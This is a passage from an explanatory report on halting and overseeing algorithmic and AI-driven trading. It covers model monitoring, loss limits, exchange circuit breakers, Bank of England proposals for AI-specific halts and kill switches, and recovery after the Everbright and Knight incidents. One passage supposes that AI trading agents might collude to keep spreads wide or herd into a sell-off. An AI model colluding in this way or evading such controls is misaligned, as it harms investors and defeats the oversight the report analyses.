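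Much of the argument concerned the stop-loss, the most important safety limit on a $1.5 billion position. Li's lawyers called the 1.4% level "crude and inappropriate". Three people closely involved gave incompatible accounts of who or what controlled the limit. Li said he had been told that K1 would work out a suitable level each day from market conditions. Raffaele Costa, who had sold him the strategy, said he had told Li that people would set it. The founder of 42.cx, the Austrian company that developed K1, said in an interview that K1 was never designed to set stop-losses.

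Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) said the court would have to consider how K1 worked, what Tyndaris had said about it and how much human intervention was appropriate. The court never ruled on these questions because the parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025). The case therefore sets no precedent on who pays when an AI system loses money or whether a client may insist on a suspension.

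The returns were not enough to settle the argument either. A sound strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about a third of all ten-week periods, and K1 had traded for roughly that long. Almost all of the loss came from one trade. A wider stop-loss might have avoided it, but on another day it would have made the loss larger. The parties would have avoided much of the dispute, without anyone having to judge the model, if a contract had stated who set the stop-loss, when the client could suspend trading, and whether fees would continue.

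### Evidence other than profit

A model's profit depends on the quality of its forecasts, luck, trading costs and the size of each position. A firm can often tell sooner whether the model is broken by examining some of these separately than by looking at profit alone.

Input checks compare the data entering the model with the data used to train it. They can detect a frozen price feed or a supplier's change of units within minutes. They can also show that the market has moved outside the range of the training data, for example if interest rates reach 6% and the training data stopped at 3%. The forecasts may still be right, but the firm has a reason to trade smaller amounts until it knows. The checks can't detect a change in the relationship the model relies on. If small companies' shares used to rise when rates fell and no longer do, every input may look normal.

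Retraining a model on last month's strange data can make an input warning disappear without solving the problem, because those data become part of the new baseline. The firm should therefore also keep comparing inputs with the original baseline. Opaque models often take in so many inputs that some fail this check by chance. If each of 1,000 inputs has a 1% daily false-alarm rate, staff will receive ten false alarms a day on average. Text is harder still to check, because a news article has no normal range. The currency dealer in FMSB's example uses language models to reduce text to a signal, which staff can test like any other forecast.

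Forecast errors are more direct evidence, and how quickly they accumulate depends on how many independent forecasts the model makes. Suppose a sound model predicts the direction of a share price correctly 52% of the time and a broken one 50%. To detect a broken model 80% of the time, while wrongly flagging a sound one 5% of the time, a firm needs about 3,900 forecasts. A model that makes 200 independent forecasts a day reaches that number in 20 trading days, but one that makes at most one forecast each morning, as K1 did, would need more than 15 years. Forecasts for 200 similar shares can succeed or fail together. If each day's 200 forecasts contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the test takes about a year and a half.

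A firm can speed this up by recording every forecast, including those it did not trade on. Some forecasts are also much easier to check than forecasts of share prices. If a VWAP algorithm's volume forecast is usually off by 10% but is off by 25% every day for a week, staff don't need a long statistical test.

Opacity barely weakens this kind of evidence, which needs only forecasts and outcomes, although FMSB warns that complexity or a shortage of expertise could make underperformance harder to detect. Frequent retraining is a bigger obstacle. If the firm retrains a model every night, each version produces only one day of forecasts. Staff must then combine forecasts from many versions and judge the training procedure as a whole, which can hide one bad version among many good ones.

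A model's trading behaviour can change before its profits do. It may start to hold positions for twice as long, trade a larger share of the market's volume or put more money into one industry. Staff can compare this behaviour with the ranges they saw in testing. Retraining should change a model's behaviour somewhat, so developers should write down the changes they expect before they release the new version. If the model is opaque, nobody may be able to explain an unexpected change, and the firm then has to decide whether to accept the new behaviour without knowing its cause.

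The last method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved model and run it on live data without sending its orders. If the live model loses money and the frozen one does not, the likely cause is an update or a fault in the live system. If both lose money, the cause is a change in the market, a flaw in the model from the start, or bad luck.

The firm can detect a difference sooner by comparing the two versions because both face the same market, so much of the noise in their returns cancels out. If the versions have equal volatility and a correlation of 0.95, the difference between their returns has about a third of the volatility of either one (√(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.32). If the updates have reduced the Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0, the firm can detect the gap in about seven months instead of 6.2 years. However, the frozen copy's profits are simulated and leave out the effect its orders would have had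 on prices, so the firm must estimate that cost.

Comparing a model with its copy also won't reveal an error that was there from the start, such as the one in AXA Rosenberg's 2007 model. An old copy becomes a poor standard as markets change, and a firm that retrains often may need several copies of different ages. FMSB regards reproducible output under equivalent conditions as a minimum for validation. Firms can usually reproduce output by saving the data, the software version and the random numbers the model used, but this may be impossible when an outside supplier runs the model and replaces it without keeping the old version. A model that learns from its own trades is also hard to reproduce, because a copy that never trades has nothing to learn from.

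Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. After one losing year, the model in the first example had a 26% chance of being broken. If an input warning is five times as common among broken models as among sound ones, seeing one raises that chance to 64%. This calculation holds only if the warning is separate evidence from the loss. A market crisis could cause both in a sound model, and counting them as two signs would then exaggerate the case for stopping it.

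### Loss limits agreed in advance

A firm can decide before a model starts trading how large a loss it will accept, for example by using Landolfi's tables. For a Sharpe ratio of 1 over three years, the limit is a drawdown of 1.89 times annual volatility, or about 19% for a strategy with 10% volatility. Landolfi treats a larger drawdown as the moment to lower the assumed Sharpe ratio or stop the strategy.

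On the same assumptions, one sound model in ten would reach that limit, as would slightly more than half of worthless ones. If 10% of the firm's models are worthless, more than six in ten of those that reach the limit will be sound. A breach is therefore a good reason to investigate a model and reduce its position, but a poor reason to drop it permanently.

The main reason to set a loss limit in advance is that people who are losing money can always explain the latest loss and find a reason to expect a recovery. They can also cite August 2007 as a respectable example. If the limit is in writing, they have to justify departing from a plan they agreed to. Clients can also see from the limit how much they may lose. A limit may be essential for a strategy that uses a lot of borrowed money, because otherwise lenders will impose a worse one.

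A manager who decides during the losses can use evidence that nobody foresaw when setting the limit. In August 2007, a manager could have noticed that similar funds were losing money on the same days, which a fixed limit could not take into account. Limits also harm firms collectively when many hold the same positions and set them at similar levels, because each firm's sales push the others past their limits. A badly chosen limit can also turn a temporary fall into a permanent loss, as VWM complained.

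Combining the two is probably better than using either alone. At the first limit, the firm would automatically halve the model's positions and begin a review with a fixed end date. If a sound model earns $10 million a year, trading at half size for a three-month review would cost $1.25 million on average, a modest price for time to examine the forecasts and run the frozen copy. At a second, deeper limit, the firm would stop the model and restart it only with new evidence that it works. In either case, the firm could reduce positions gradually to avoid adding to the kind of selling that hurt funds in 2007.

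### Who gains from waiting

The researcher who built the model usually knows the most about it and may be right that the losses are ordinary, but could lose a bonus and several years' work if the firm stops it. Risk staff have the opposite incentive. They are blamed for a large loss but get little credit for profits the firm would have missed by stopping the model, so they may favour stopping too soon. The argument can last for months even if both sides are honest, because each can point to a real weakness in the other's evidence.

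Fees can distort the decision further. Many hedge funds charge a share of profits, but only after the fund has passed its previous peak. A fund that is 15% below the peak must gain nearly 18% before it can charge that fee again. Its managers may be tempted to take larger risks, since they share in a recovery and the client bears any further loss. The management firm's board also has a reason to keep a losing model running if the firm collects a fixed percentage of the money it manages, because suspending the model encourages clients to leave.

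The client can have good reasons to stop a sound model. The money may be borrowed, or the client may need it next year, too soon to wait out a two-year drawdown that the manager correctly calls normal. The client also sees less of the evidence. A client who receives only monthly returns has twelve figures a year, while the manager may have thousands of forecasts. If the manager wants the client to wait, it should share the forecast record and the results of the frozen copy or, if the details are secret, let an independent reviewer see them.

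The board can settle some of this before anyone has a loss to defend. For each important model, it can ask for one page stating the expected Sharpe ratio and volatility, the two loss limits, the other evidence a review will use and the date by which the review must end. If the researcher disagrees, the risk function should decide, but a dispute about a model large enough to threaten the firm should go to the board's risk committee. If the evidence is still unclear on the final date, the model should stay at half size until the next review, so that neither side can win by prolonging the argument.

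## Halts imposed by exchanges and authorities

An exchange or a regulator can stop a firm's trading even if the firm objects or has noticed nothing wrong. A halt can affect one firm, one share or the whole market. The first row of the table covers EU and UK rules, and the other rows cover US rules.

| Halt | Trigger | Duration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A venue cuts off a member | Disorderly trading, or a request from the member, its clearing firm or the regulator | Until the venue restores access | The venue's staff |
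| Pause in one share | The best price stays at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds | Five minutes, or longer if the share's main exchange cannot reopen it in an orderly way | Nobody; it is automatic |
| Market-wide circuit breaker, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close, before 3:25 pm | 15 minutes | Nobody; it is automatic |
| Market-wide circuit breaker, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20% below the previous close | The rest of the day | Nobody; it is automatic |
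| Suspension of one security | The SEC believes that investors' protection and the public interest require it | Up to 10 business days | The SEC |
| Suspension of all trading on an exchange | The same | Up to 90 days | The SEC, unless the president objects |

For a large company's share, the price band normally extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. The band follows the price, so a share can still fall a long way in several steps. The market-wide breaker measures the fall from the previous day's close, so it catches a slow slide that the bands allow. European venues set their own thresholds, and a breach usually starts a short auction. Traders submit orders for a few minutes, and the venue then matches as many as it can at a single price.

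### What changed after Knight Capital

The SEC approved the price bands and the current market-wide thresholds two months before Knight Capital's failure in August 2012, and both took effect in April 2013. Neither protects well against a fault like Knight's, which can cause a firm huge losses across many stocks without moving most of their prices far. To stop such a fault, an exchange needs a way to halt one firm while everyone else keeps trading.

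Over the following years, US exchanges introduced tools that automatically cut off a member's trading at a limit set by the member or by the clearing firm that guarantees its trades. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and operators of other central systems to test their technology and report serious failures. The regulation does not cover ordinary brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

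The EU went further and, since 2018, has required venues to be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its waiting orders. Venues can use this kill function when a member asks for help because its own switch has failed, when the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders, or after a suspension.

A venue can monitor only the orders it receives. If a faulty router sends $60 million of orders a minute, spread evenly over ten venues, each receives $6 million, which may look like orders from a busy client. The clearing firm can add up the trades from all ten, but it may get the figures later. Only the firm's own switch can stop everything at once, so outside halts are mainly useful when that switch is broken or nobody will press it.

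### Two kinds of pause on 6 May 2010

During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, one pause seems to have helped and others did harm. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 pm New York time, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. By 2:45 pm, the buy orders waiting in the futures market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

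At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the futures for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. Selling pressure eased and buyers came back. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

Meanwhile, many of the firms that normally quote prices for shares had stopped too. Their systems paused automatically after a large price move so that staff could check the data and the firm's risk. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Investors' orders to sell at any price then met placeholder quotes as low as a penny, which market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before.

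The exchange stopped buyers and sellers together, so nobody could trade at a bad price during the pause, while the firms stopped only their own trading and other people's sell orders kept arriving. The break-even formula for an emergency halt leaves out the harm that a firm's pause does to others. If 20 market makers all pause after the same fall, each pause makes the others more damaging.

The famous five-second pause in futures trading is limited evidence that halts work, because it happened only once and the price might have recovered without it. It also did not protect shares, many of which traded at their worst prices after the futures had started to recover. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and the lowest threshold at the time was a 10% fall.

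### A thousand pauses in one day

The price bands adopted after 2010 were tested hardest on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening. The SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. The S&P 500 did not fall by the 7% needed to halt trading across the whole market.

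Pauses in some securities made others harder to trade. A market maker in an exchange-traded fund compares the fund's price with the value of the shares the fund holds, and limits its risk by selling those shares when it buys the fund. If some of the shares are paused, the market maker can't tell what the fund is worth or fully offset its position. It then quotes much lower prices or none at all, the fund's price drops, and the fund is paused too.

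The bands also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 reopens at $75 after a pause because few buyers were ready. A 10% band around $75 stops it from trading above $82.50. The price reaches that limit within seconds, and the fund is paused again. It would need about three such steps to get back to $100 (75 × 1.1³ ≈ 99.8), and each pause would delay trading at prices closer to the fund's value.

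The difficulty in August 2015 was mostly in restarting trading, and exchanges later changed the reopening procedure. A pause that ends before buyers have returned can do more harm than no pause. If there are too many orders on one side, the main exchange now keeps the share paused and gradually widens the range of prices at which it may reopen.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall or rise in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 12 minutes of the opening. About two minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7% and the market closed. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

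China's thresholds were far too close together. After a 5% fall paused trading, a further drop of only 2.1% closed the market for the day. In the US, the market must drop another 6.5% after the first pause to reach the second. In March 2020, the US market hit its first threshold on four days, pausing trading each time, but never reached the second.

China's securities regulator said the breaker had produced a "magnet effect", in which people rush to sell because they fear a halt will trap them. It probably did, but the currency was also weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with no breaker in force, the index fell about 5% again.

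Research on the magnet effect is divided. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models a market in which investors know that trading will stop at a set price. In the model, some investors cut their holdings early when the market nears that price, which raises volatility and makes the halt more likely. The circuit breaker also narrows the day's price range, and investors as a group may end up better or worse off.

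Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) studied the New York Stock Exchange on 27 October 1997, when trading stopped twice, and found that traders brought their trades forward before the second halt. In Taiwan, where shares could move at most 7% a day, Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, a pattern called the magnet effect, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms also found none in trading during March 2020, although its members run the system they were judging.

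These results are consistent with each other if traders mainly fear being unable to trade for a long time. A Spanish auction lasted minutes, while a Taiwanese investor could be unable to trade until the next day. But the effect is hard to measure, because prices near a threshold are already falling for other reasons, and nobody can observe how fast they would have fallen without the halt.

### The Bank of England raises a market-wide AI halt

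All these breakers respond to price moves, whatever the cause. In 2026 the Bank of England began to ask whether markets also need a halt aimed at AI. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) suggested studying guardrails that would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". The Bank could also study whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough and whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. She presented the halt as a question for research and did not specify what would trigger it, how long it would last or who would decide. She also doubts that people can approve every action an agent takes, so another safeguard would be needed.

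Other Bank officials have made related points without proposing a design. Harding (2026) reports in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* that Governor Andrew Bailey argued in September that people must understand and control powerful AI systems before turning to regulation. Bailey wanted credible points of intervention, but he was discussing advanced AI in general rather than trading.

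Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Collusion would be especially hard to stop with a circuit breaker. If several agents learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices wide, investors would pay more every day, but there would be no crash to trigger a halt. In a 2024 speech quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall said firms should give every trading algorithm internal stop limits and a kill switch under human oversight, and the trading manager should be answerable for any harm.

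In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee points to recent incidents that show how hard it is to control AI agents, whether singly or in groups. It treats this mainly as a cyber and operational risk. The committee does not propose a market-wide AI halt in any of the headline judgements in the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for that month. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

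The industry holds that nobody has yet observed fully autonomous trading, so such a halt would have nothing to stop. The main evidence is the FMSB review of its own members' practice. Breeden makes a similar assessment but cites the same review, so hers is not independent confirmation. Some members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts that advises the Bank and the FCA, also asked whether AI creates dangers that ordinary algorithmic trading does not. Others replied that AI systems can respond differently to the same input and operate at a larger scale, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February.

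The industry may be right about the present, which is a reason to delay using a halt. It is still worth studying one now, because a halt designed during a crisis would probably have thresholds as poorly chosen as China's.

### What Project Logos can test

The Bank is studying common behaviour among AI agents with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched on 4 June, puts agents built on large language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Researchers compare the agents' decisions with those of simulated managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know how the agents interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints, and which conditions make them act alike.

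The concern is that many firms may rely on the same few language models. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank's testing will focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off. According to BIS, the researchers also plan to introduce stress and uncertainty and to test interventions. The project was still under way in late November, and its partners have announced its design but no results.

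In a simulation, researchers can replay the same crash and change only one thing each time, which nobody can do in a live market. They can run the crash with and without AI agents, or with a halt at 5% and then at 7%. They could also give every agent the same language model in one run and five different models in the next.

But the agents in Logos are portfolio managers, which decide what to own. The failures most like those of 2010 happen among execution algorithms and market makers, which decide within seconds how to trade. A simulation could show that 80 funds all want to sell, but not whether anyone would buy. The Bank can therefore learn more from the project about whether agents herd than about where to set a halt. Even the results on herding will depend on the language models and instructions the researchers choose, and firms may replace both within months.

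### Telling AI orders from others

To target AI trading with a halt, an exchange or authority needs a way to recognise AI orders. Trading venues in the EU and the UK already keep codes identifying the algorithm that made each investment decision and the algorithm that executed it, but these codes don't show whether an algorithm uses AI.

Even a complete label would not settle which systems a halt should cover. In the VWAP example, AI forecasts the day's volume and conventional code sends the orders. A halt that included such algorithms would cover a large part of ordinary trading, while one limited to agents that send their own orders would miss funds whose traders manually place orders for portfolios chosen by an AI model. Firms would also have a reason to describe their systems as conventional, so they could keep trading during a halt.

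It would be more practical to record which outside models each algorithm depends on. If a widely used model began to give bad answers, the authority could identify the algorithms using it and halt only those. Firms already need most of this information for their own inventories. However, according to the Bank of England minutes, members of the AI Consortium warned in February that systems built on different models can still fail together, for instance because they share infrastructure.

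An authority could instead cut off an AI agent's access to the financial system. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, argues that withdrawing agents' access to payment and card networks could serve as a kill switch. The withdrawal would not need perfect enforcement, because so much finance passes through a few networks. On an exchange, though, an AI agent's orders arrive through a member that also handles pension funds' orders and its own hedges, so cutting off the member would stop all of them.

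A government can also act on the company that supplies the model, as in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to disable two of its models for every customer. This would be quick, but it could also disrupt payments or customer service that rely on the same model. It would not work for open-weight models, which firms can download and run on their own computers.

### Detecting common behaviour before prices move

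Suppose 100 funds, each with £5 billion, use the same language model to interpret news. The model misinterprets an announcement and recommends that each fund sell shares worth 2% of its portfolio. Each fund sells £100 million of shares, which is within its own limits, and no firm can see anything unusual, but the market receives £10 billion of sell orders.

Authorities can't see a trading problem in time to act before prices move. UK firms have until the end of the next working day to report their completed trades to the FCA. Venues see orders immediately, but each sees only the orders sent to it. An authority would therefore need a live feed from all the main venues and someone to watch it at all times.

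According to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which reproduces the record of the June meeting, an outage at a shared supplier could spread within minutes, while correlated errors might spread slowly and become visible only when somebody compares firms. Members therefore suggested that firms voluntarily report their systems' outputs. Legal 500 reports that the FCA also plans to apply its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses. Such reports could help with slow-spreading errors but would arrive too late for an outage that spreads within minutes.

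Even with a live feed, the authority could not tell a shared mistake from a shared response to real news. If a large bank fails, 80 of the 100 funds may sell at the same moment for good reasons, and a halt would only delay them. False alarms would be a bigger problem than on a trading desk, because a true AI meltdown would probably be rarer than a desk's fault. If one occurred every ten years, or 2,500 trading days, an alarm as accurate as the desk's in the earlier example would be right about 4% of the times it sounded. For it to be right half the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% of days to about one day in 2,500.

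A 4% chance could still justify a five-second pause, which does little harm, but could hardly justify stopping a country's AI trading for an afternoon. It is also unclear who would decide. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that if the Bank saw a problem with AI in markets, it would tend to tell the firms first and then the regulators. That approach suits a risk that builds over months, but an emergency would need one person on duty with the power to act.

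### Stopping the sellers without losing the buyers

The firms' own pauses in 2010 show the danger of stopping one group of traders while others continue. An AI halt could carry the same danger, depending on whether the AI is buying or selling. If investors want to sell £10 billion of shares and others are willing to buy £8 billion, there are buyers for 80% of the sales.

| AI's share of selling | AI's share of buying | Left to sell after the halt | Left to buy after the halt | Sales with a buyer |
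|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | £4 billion | £4.8 billion | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | £5 billion | £4 billion | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | £6 billion | £3.2 billion | 53% |

The halt helps only if AI accounts for more of the selling than of the buying. Nobody publishes these proportions, and they could change within minutes, as market makers that were buying start to sell what they hold.

The authority could block only AI systems' sell orders and let them keep buying. This would protect the buyers for a while, but a market maker that can't resell its shares will soon stop buying. A fund that has to repay its investors would also be unable to sell shares to raise the money, and funds that feared this could sell earlier, as in the research on the magnet effect.

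A halt to AI trading would also miss selling that doesn't require AI. In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee found that hedge funds had worsened a fall in AI companies' shares by selling to reduce their borrowing. In South Korea, funds that borrow to multiply the market's daily return had done the same by rebalancing after prices fell (Bank of England).

Consortium members doubted whether kill switches and circuit breakers could keep up with AI agents. This objection is strong against a halt that officials must order, but weak against an exchange's automatic pause, which worked within seconds in 2010. Existing breakers also don't need to identify AI agents, because they stop everyone.

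A workable arrangement would probably start with the trading pause that exchanges already use. During the pause, the authority could ask the most active firms which models their algorithms depend on and whether any of them has gone wrong. If several firms named the same model, the authority could order them to stop using it for new positions while letting them reduce existing ones. The exchange would then reopen with an auction, and extend the pause if too few buyers appeared. Fifteen minutes is very little time for this, so the authority and the firms would have to rehearse it, including what to do if the model's supplier cannot be reached.

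## Repairing the damage and restarting

After a halt, the firm still holds the positions that the faulty system's trades created. Over the next hours and days, staff must deal with those positions, tell people outside the firm what happened, and find out whether the system is safe to use again. They usually have to start before anyone knows the cause.

### The first hour

Staff should first check that orders have stopped at every venue, using the venues' records because the firm's own may be wrong. When the Chinese broker Everbright Securities lost control of its software in 2013, it had to pull power plugs to stop the orders, according to Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013). Cutting the power does not cancel orders already waiting at an exchange, and it can erase data in the computer's memory that would help explain the fault.

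The next job is to measure the unwanted position. Suppose the firm's records show that a faulty algorithm bought $80 million of shares, but the venues' reports add up to $110 million. Staff may need an hour to reconcile the two figures, but they can offset $80 million in the meantime, because that reduces the risk whichever figure is right. Everbright's case shows why a lawyer should first confirm that the firm is free to trade.

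While some staff diagnose the fault, someone else should ask the trading venues to cancel the mistaken trades. US stock exchanges generally require a firm to ask within 30 minutes of the trade, so the request can't wait for the diagnosis.

How fast a firm should sell depends on the cost of selling quickly and the risk that prices move during a slower sale. Suppose the firm holds $100 million of unwanted shares whose prices typically move 2% a day. Selling them within minutes might lower the average sale price by 1.5%, a near-certain cost of $1.5 million. Selling evenly over a day might cost only $300,000, but the market could move in the meantime, with a standard deviation of about $1.15 million (2% of $100 million, divided by √3 because the position shrinks during the day). Selling index futures whose returns have a correlation of 0.8 with the shares would reduce that standard deviation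 to about $700,000. Hedging at once and selling slowly is therefore often best.

A hedge can create a new risk if a venue later cancels some of the trades it covers. If the firm has hedged all $100 million of its mistaken purchases and the venue cancels $40 million of them, the firm is left with a $40 million bet that prices will fall. Staff should keep the hedge easy to reverse until the venues have decided. They should also move the mistaken trades into the firm's own error account, so that clients do not pay for them, and ask clients whether to complete their interrupted orders by hand.

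### Everbright Securities, 16 August 2013

Everbright's arbitrage system sent 23.4 billion yuan of unintended buy orders to the Shanghai exchange and bought 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) of shares. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) blamed errors in how the program called its functions and the failure of a control on its spending, according to a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. Most of the times below come from the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*.

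| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | The faulty orders begin, and within two minutes the Shanghai index is up 5.96% |
| 11:07 | The exchange phones Everbright's managers, who are out of the office or do not know what has happened |
| 11:44 | The exchange announces that its own systems are working normally |
| About noon | Everbright tells the exchange that its trading system may be at fault, while its board secretary denies the rumours to a reporter |
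| 12:42 | Everbright asks the exchange to suspend trading in Everbright's own shares |
| 1:00 pm | The market reopens after lunch with no announcement, and Everbright hedges its position |
| 2:19 pm | Everbright announces the error |
| 3:00 pm | The exchange confirms that all the trades will stand |

The board secretary, Mei Jian, dismissed talk of a mistaken 7 billion yuan purchase without knowing the facts. Other rumours attributed the jump to favourable government policies or a fault at the exchange. The exchange had traced the buying to Everbright within minutes but did not tell the public. Its monitoring system averaged more than 100 alerts a day, and the exchange argued that only Everbright could say whether the orders were intentional.

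That day Everbright sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through exchange-traded funds and sold 7,130 index futures contracts. At that day's index level, the futures covered roughly 5 billion yuan of shares, so the firm had offset most of its mistaken purchase. It made 87.2 million yuan from these trades before it disclosed the error, according to CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013).

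The CSRC ruled that this was insider trading. It confiscated the gain and fined the firm five times that amount, for a total of 523 million yuan, then a record for a Chinese securities firm (China Daily, *Everbright Securities faces fines for erroneous trading*, 2013). It also banned four former executives from the industry for life (China Daily, *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*, 2013). One was the firm's president, Xu Haoming, whom the regulator also fined 600,000 yuan (SHINE, *Everbright fined, income confiscated for insider trading in market glitch*). FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine* lists misleading information among the other violations.

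The regulator's initial check found a design flaw and no human error, according to NAFMII (2013), a Chinese financial industry association. The heaviest penalties were for what people did in the three hours after the software failed.

Yang Jianbo, who ran the trading desk and was one of the four, sued the regulator. Yang argued that the hedge followed the desk's usual market-neutral strategy and that news reports had already made the error public. The second argument was awkward because the company's own board secretary had denied those reports. Beijing courts rejected the case in 2014 and the appeal in 2015.

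### Hedge first or disclose first

Everbright faced a real loss if it did not hedge. Between the lunch break and the announcement, the index fell by about 3.1%. An unhedged position of 7.27 billion yuan that moved with the index would have lost roughly 220 million yuan, although Everbright's own selling probably contributed to the fall.

The people who bought Everbright's futures did not know that a software fault had caused the morning's jump. Small investors who had joined the rally were worse off still, because Chinese rules prevented them from selling shares on the day they bought them. Everbright avoided this restriction by exchanging its shares for fund units, which it could sell immediately. Few small investors had enough money to do that.

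The exchange was urging Everbright to make an announcement before trading resumed at 1:00 pm. Everbright could have published two sentences during the lunch break, stating that faulty software had bought about 7 billion yuan of shares and that the firm intended to hedge. It did not need to know which line of code was wrong to publish them.

The main objection is that other traders would sell first, leaving the firm with a worse price. If the index had fallen the full 3.1% before Everbright could hedge, the firm would have lost less than half of what it paid in penalties. A smaller firm might not survive such a loss, but it could instead sell the position privately to a buyer that knows about the error. Knight Capital sold its unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount, days before outside investors rescued the firm.

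The law differs between countries. Under EU rules, acting on knowledge of one's own decision to trade is not in itself insider dealing, but it is unclear how far this protects a firm whose software traded without anyone deciding to. A firm should get legal advice on this in advance for each of its main markets. It can then tell staff that they may always cancel pending orders, but may not hedge a large mistake until the firm has announced it or the lawyer on duty has agreed. Only one person should speak to the press, and that person should check with the trading desk before confirming or denying anything.

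### Why mistaken trades usually stand

The Shanghai exchange refused to cancel Everbright's trades because each order had complied with its rules. Canceling the trades would have helped investors who bought at the inflated prices but hurt those who sold to them. The exchange compared the case with earlier ones abroad.

| Case | Mistake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fubon Securities, Taiwan, 2005 | An order for NT$8 billion instead of NT$80 million | The trades stood |
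| Mizuho Securities, Japan, 2005 | An order to sell 610,000 shares at ¥1 instead of one share at ¥610,000 | The trades stood |
| US Flash Crash, 2010 | Trades at collapsed prices | Exchanges cancelled those at least 60% away from a reference price |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Millions of unintended trades | Exchanges cancelled those at least 30% away from the opening price |

Venues are most willing to cancel a trade when the price is obviously wrong. An order for far too many shares at the market price looks like a genuine large order, so the firm normally has to keep the trades. Most of Knight's trades were too close to the market price to qualify for cancellation, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

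Fixed thresholds for cancelling trades give traders some certainty but produce arbitrary results. In 2010, someone who sold a $100 share got it back if the price was $40, but not if it was $41. Cancellation can also harm people who did nothing wrong. If a trader buys at $40 and resells at $90, and the exchange then cancels the first trade, the trader owes a share and may have to buy one at $100. A firm should therefore plan as if all its mistaken trades will stand.

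### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided a dispute between two cryptocurrency firms over whether a trading platform could reverse trades that software had made at absurd prices. Quoine ran the platform and was also its main market maker. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped posting new orders.

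By 19 April there were few orders left. The platform's software wrongly treated two customers as unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

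Quoine lost because its terms said that a filled order was "irreversible". A separate risk statement on its website said it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the statement was not part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. Neither side's staff knew of the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Because both programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the code until the trades took place. It asked whether he had programmed the price knowing that only a mistaken customer would accept it, and intending to profit from the mistake. It found that he had not, because he had set the price to keep the software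 running when market data ran out and did not expect anyone to trade at it.

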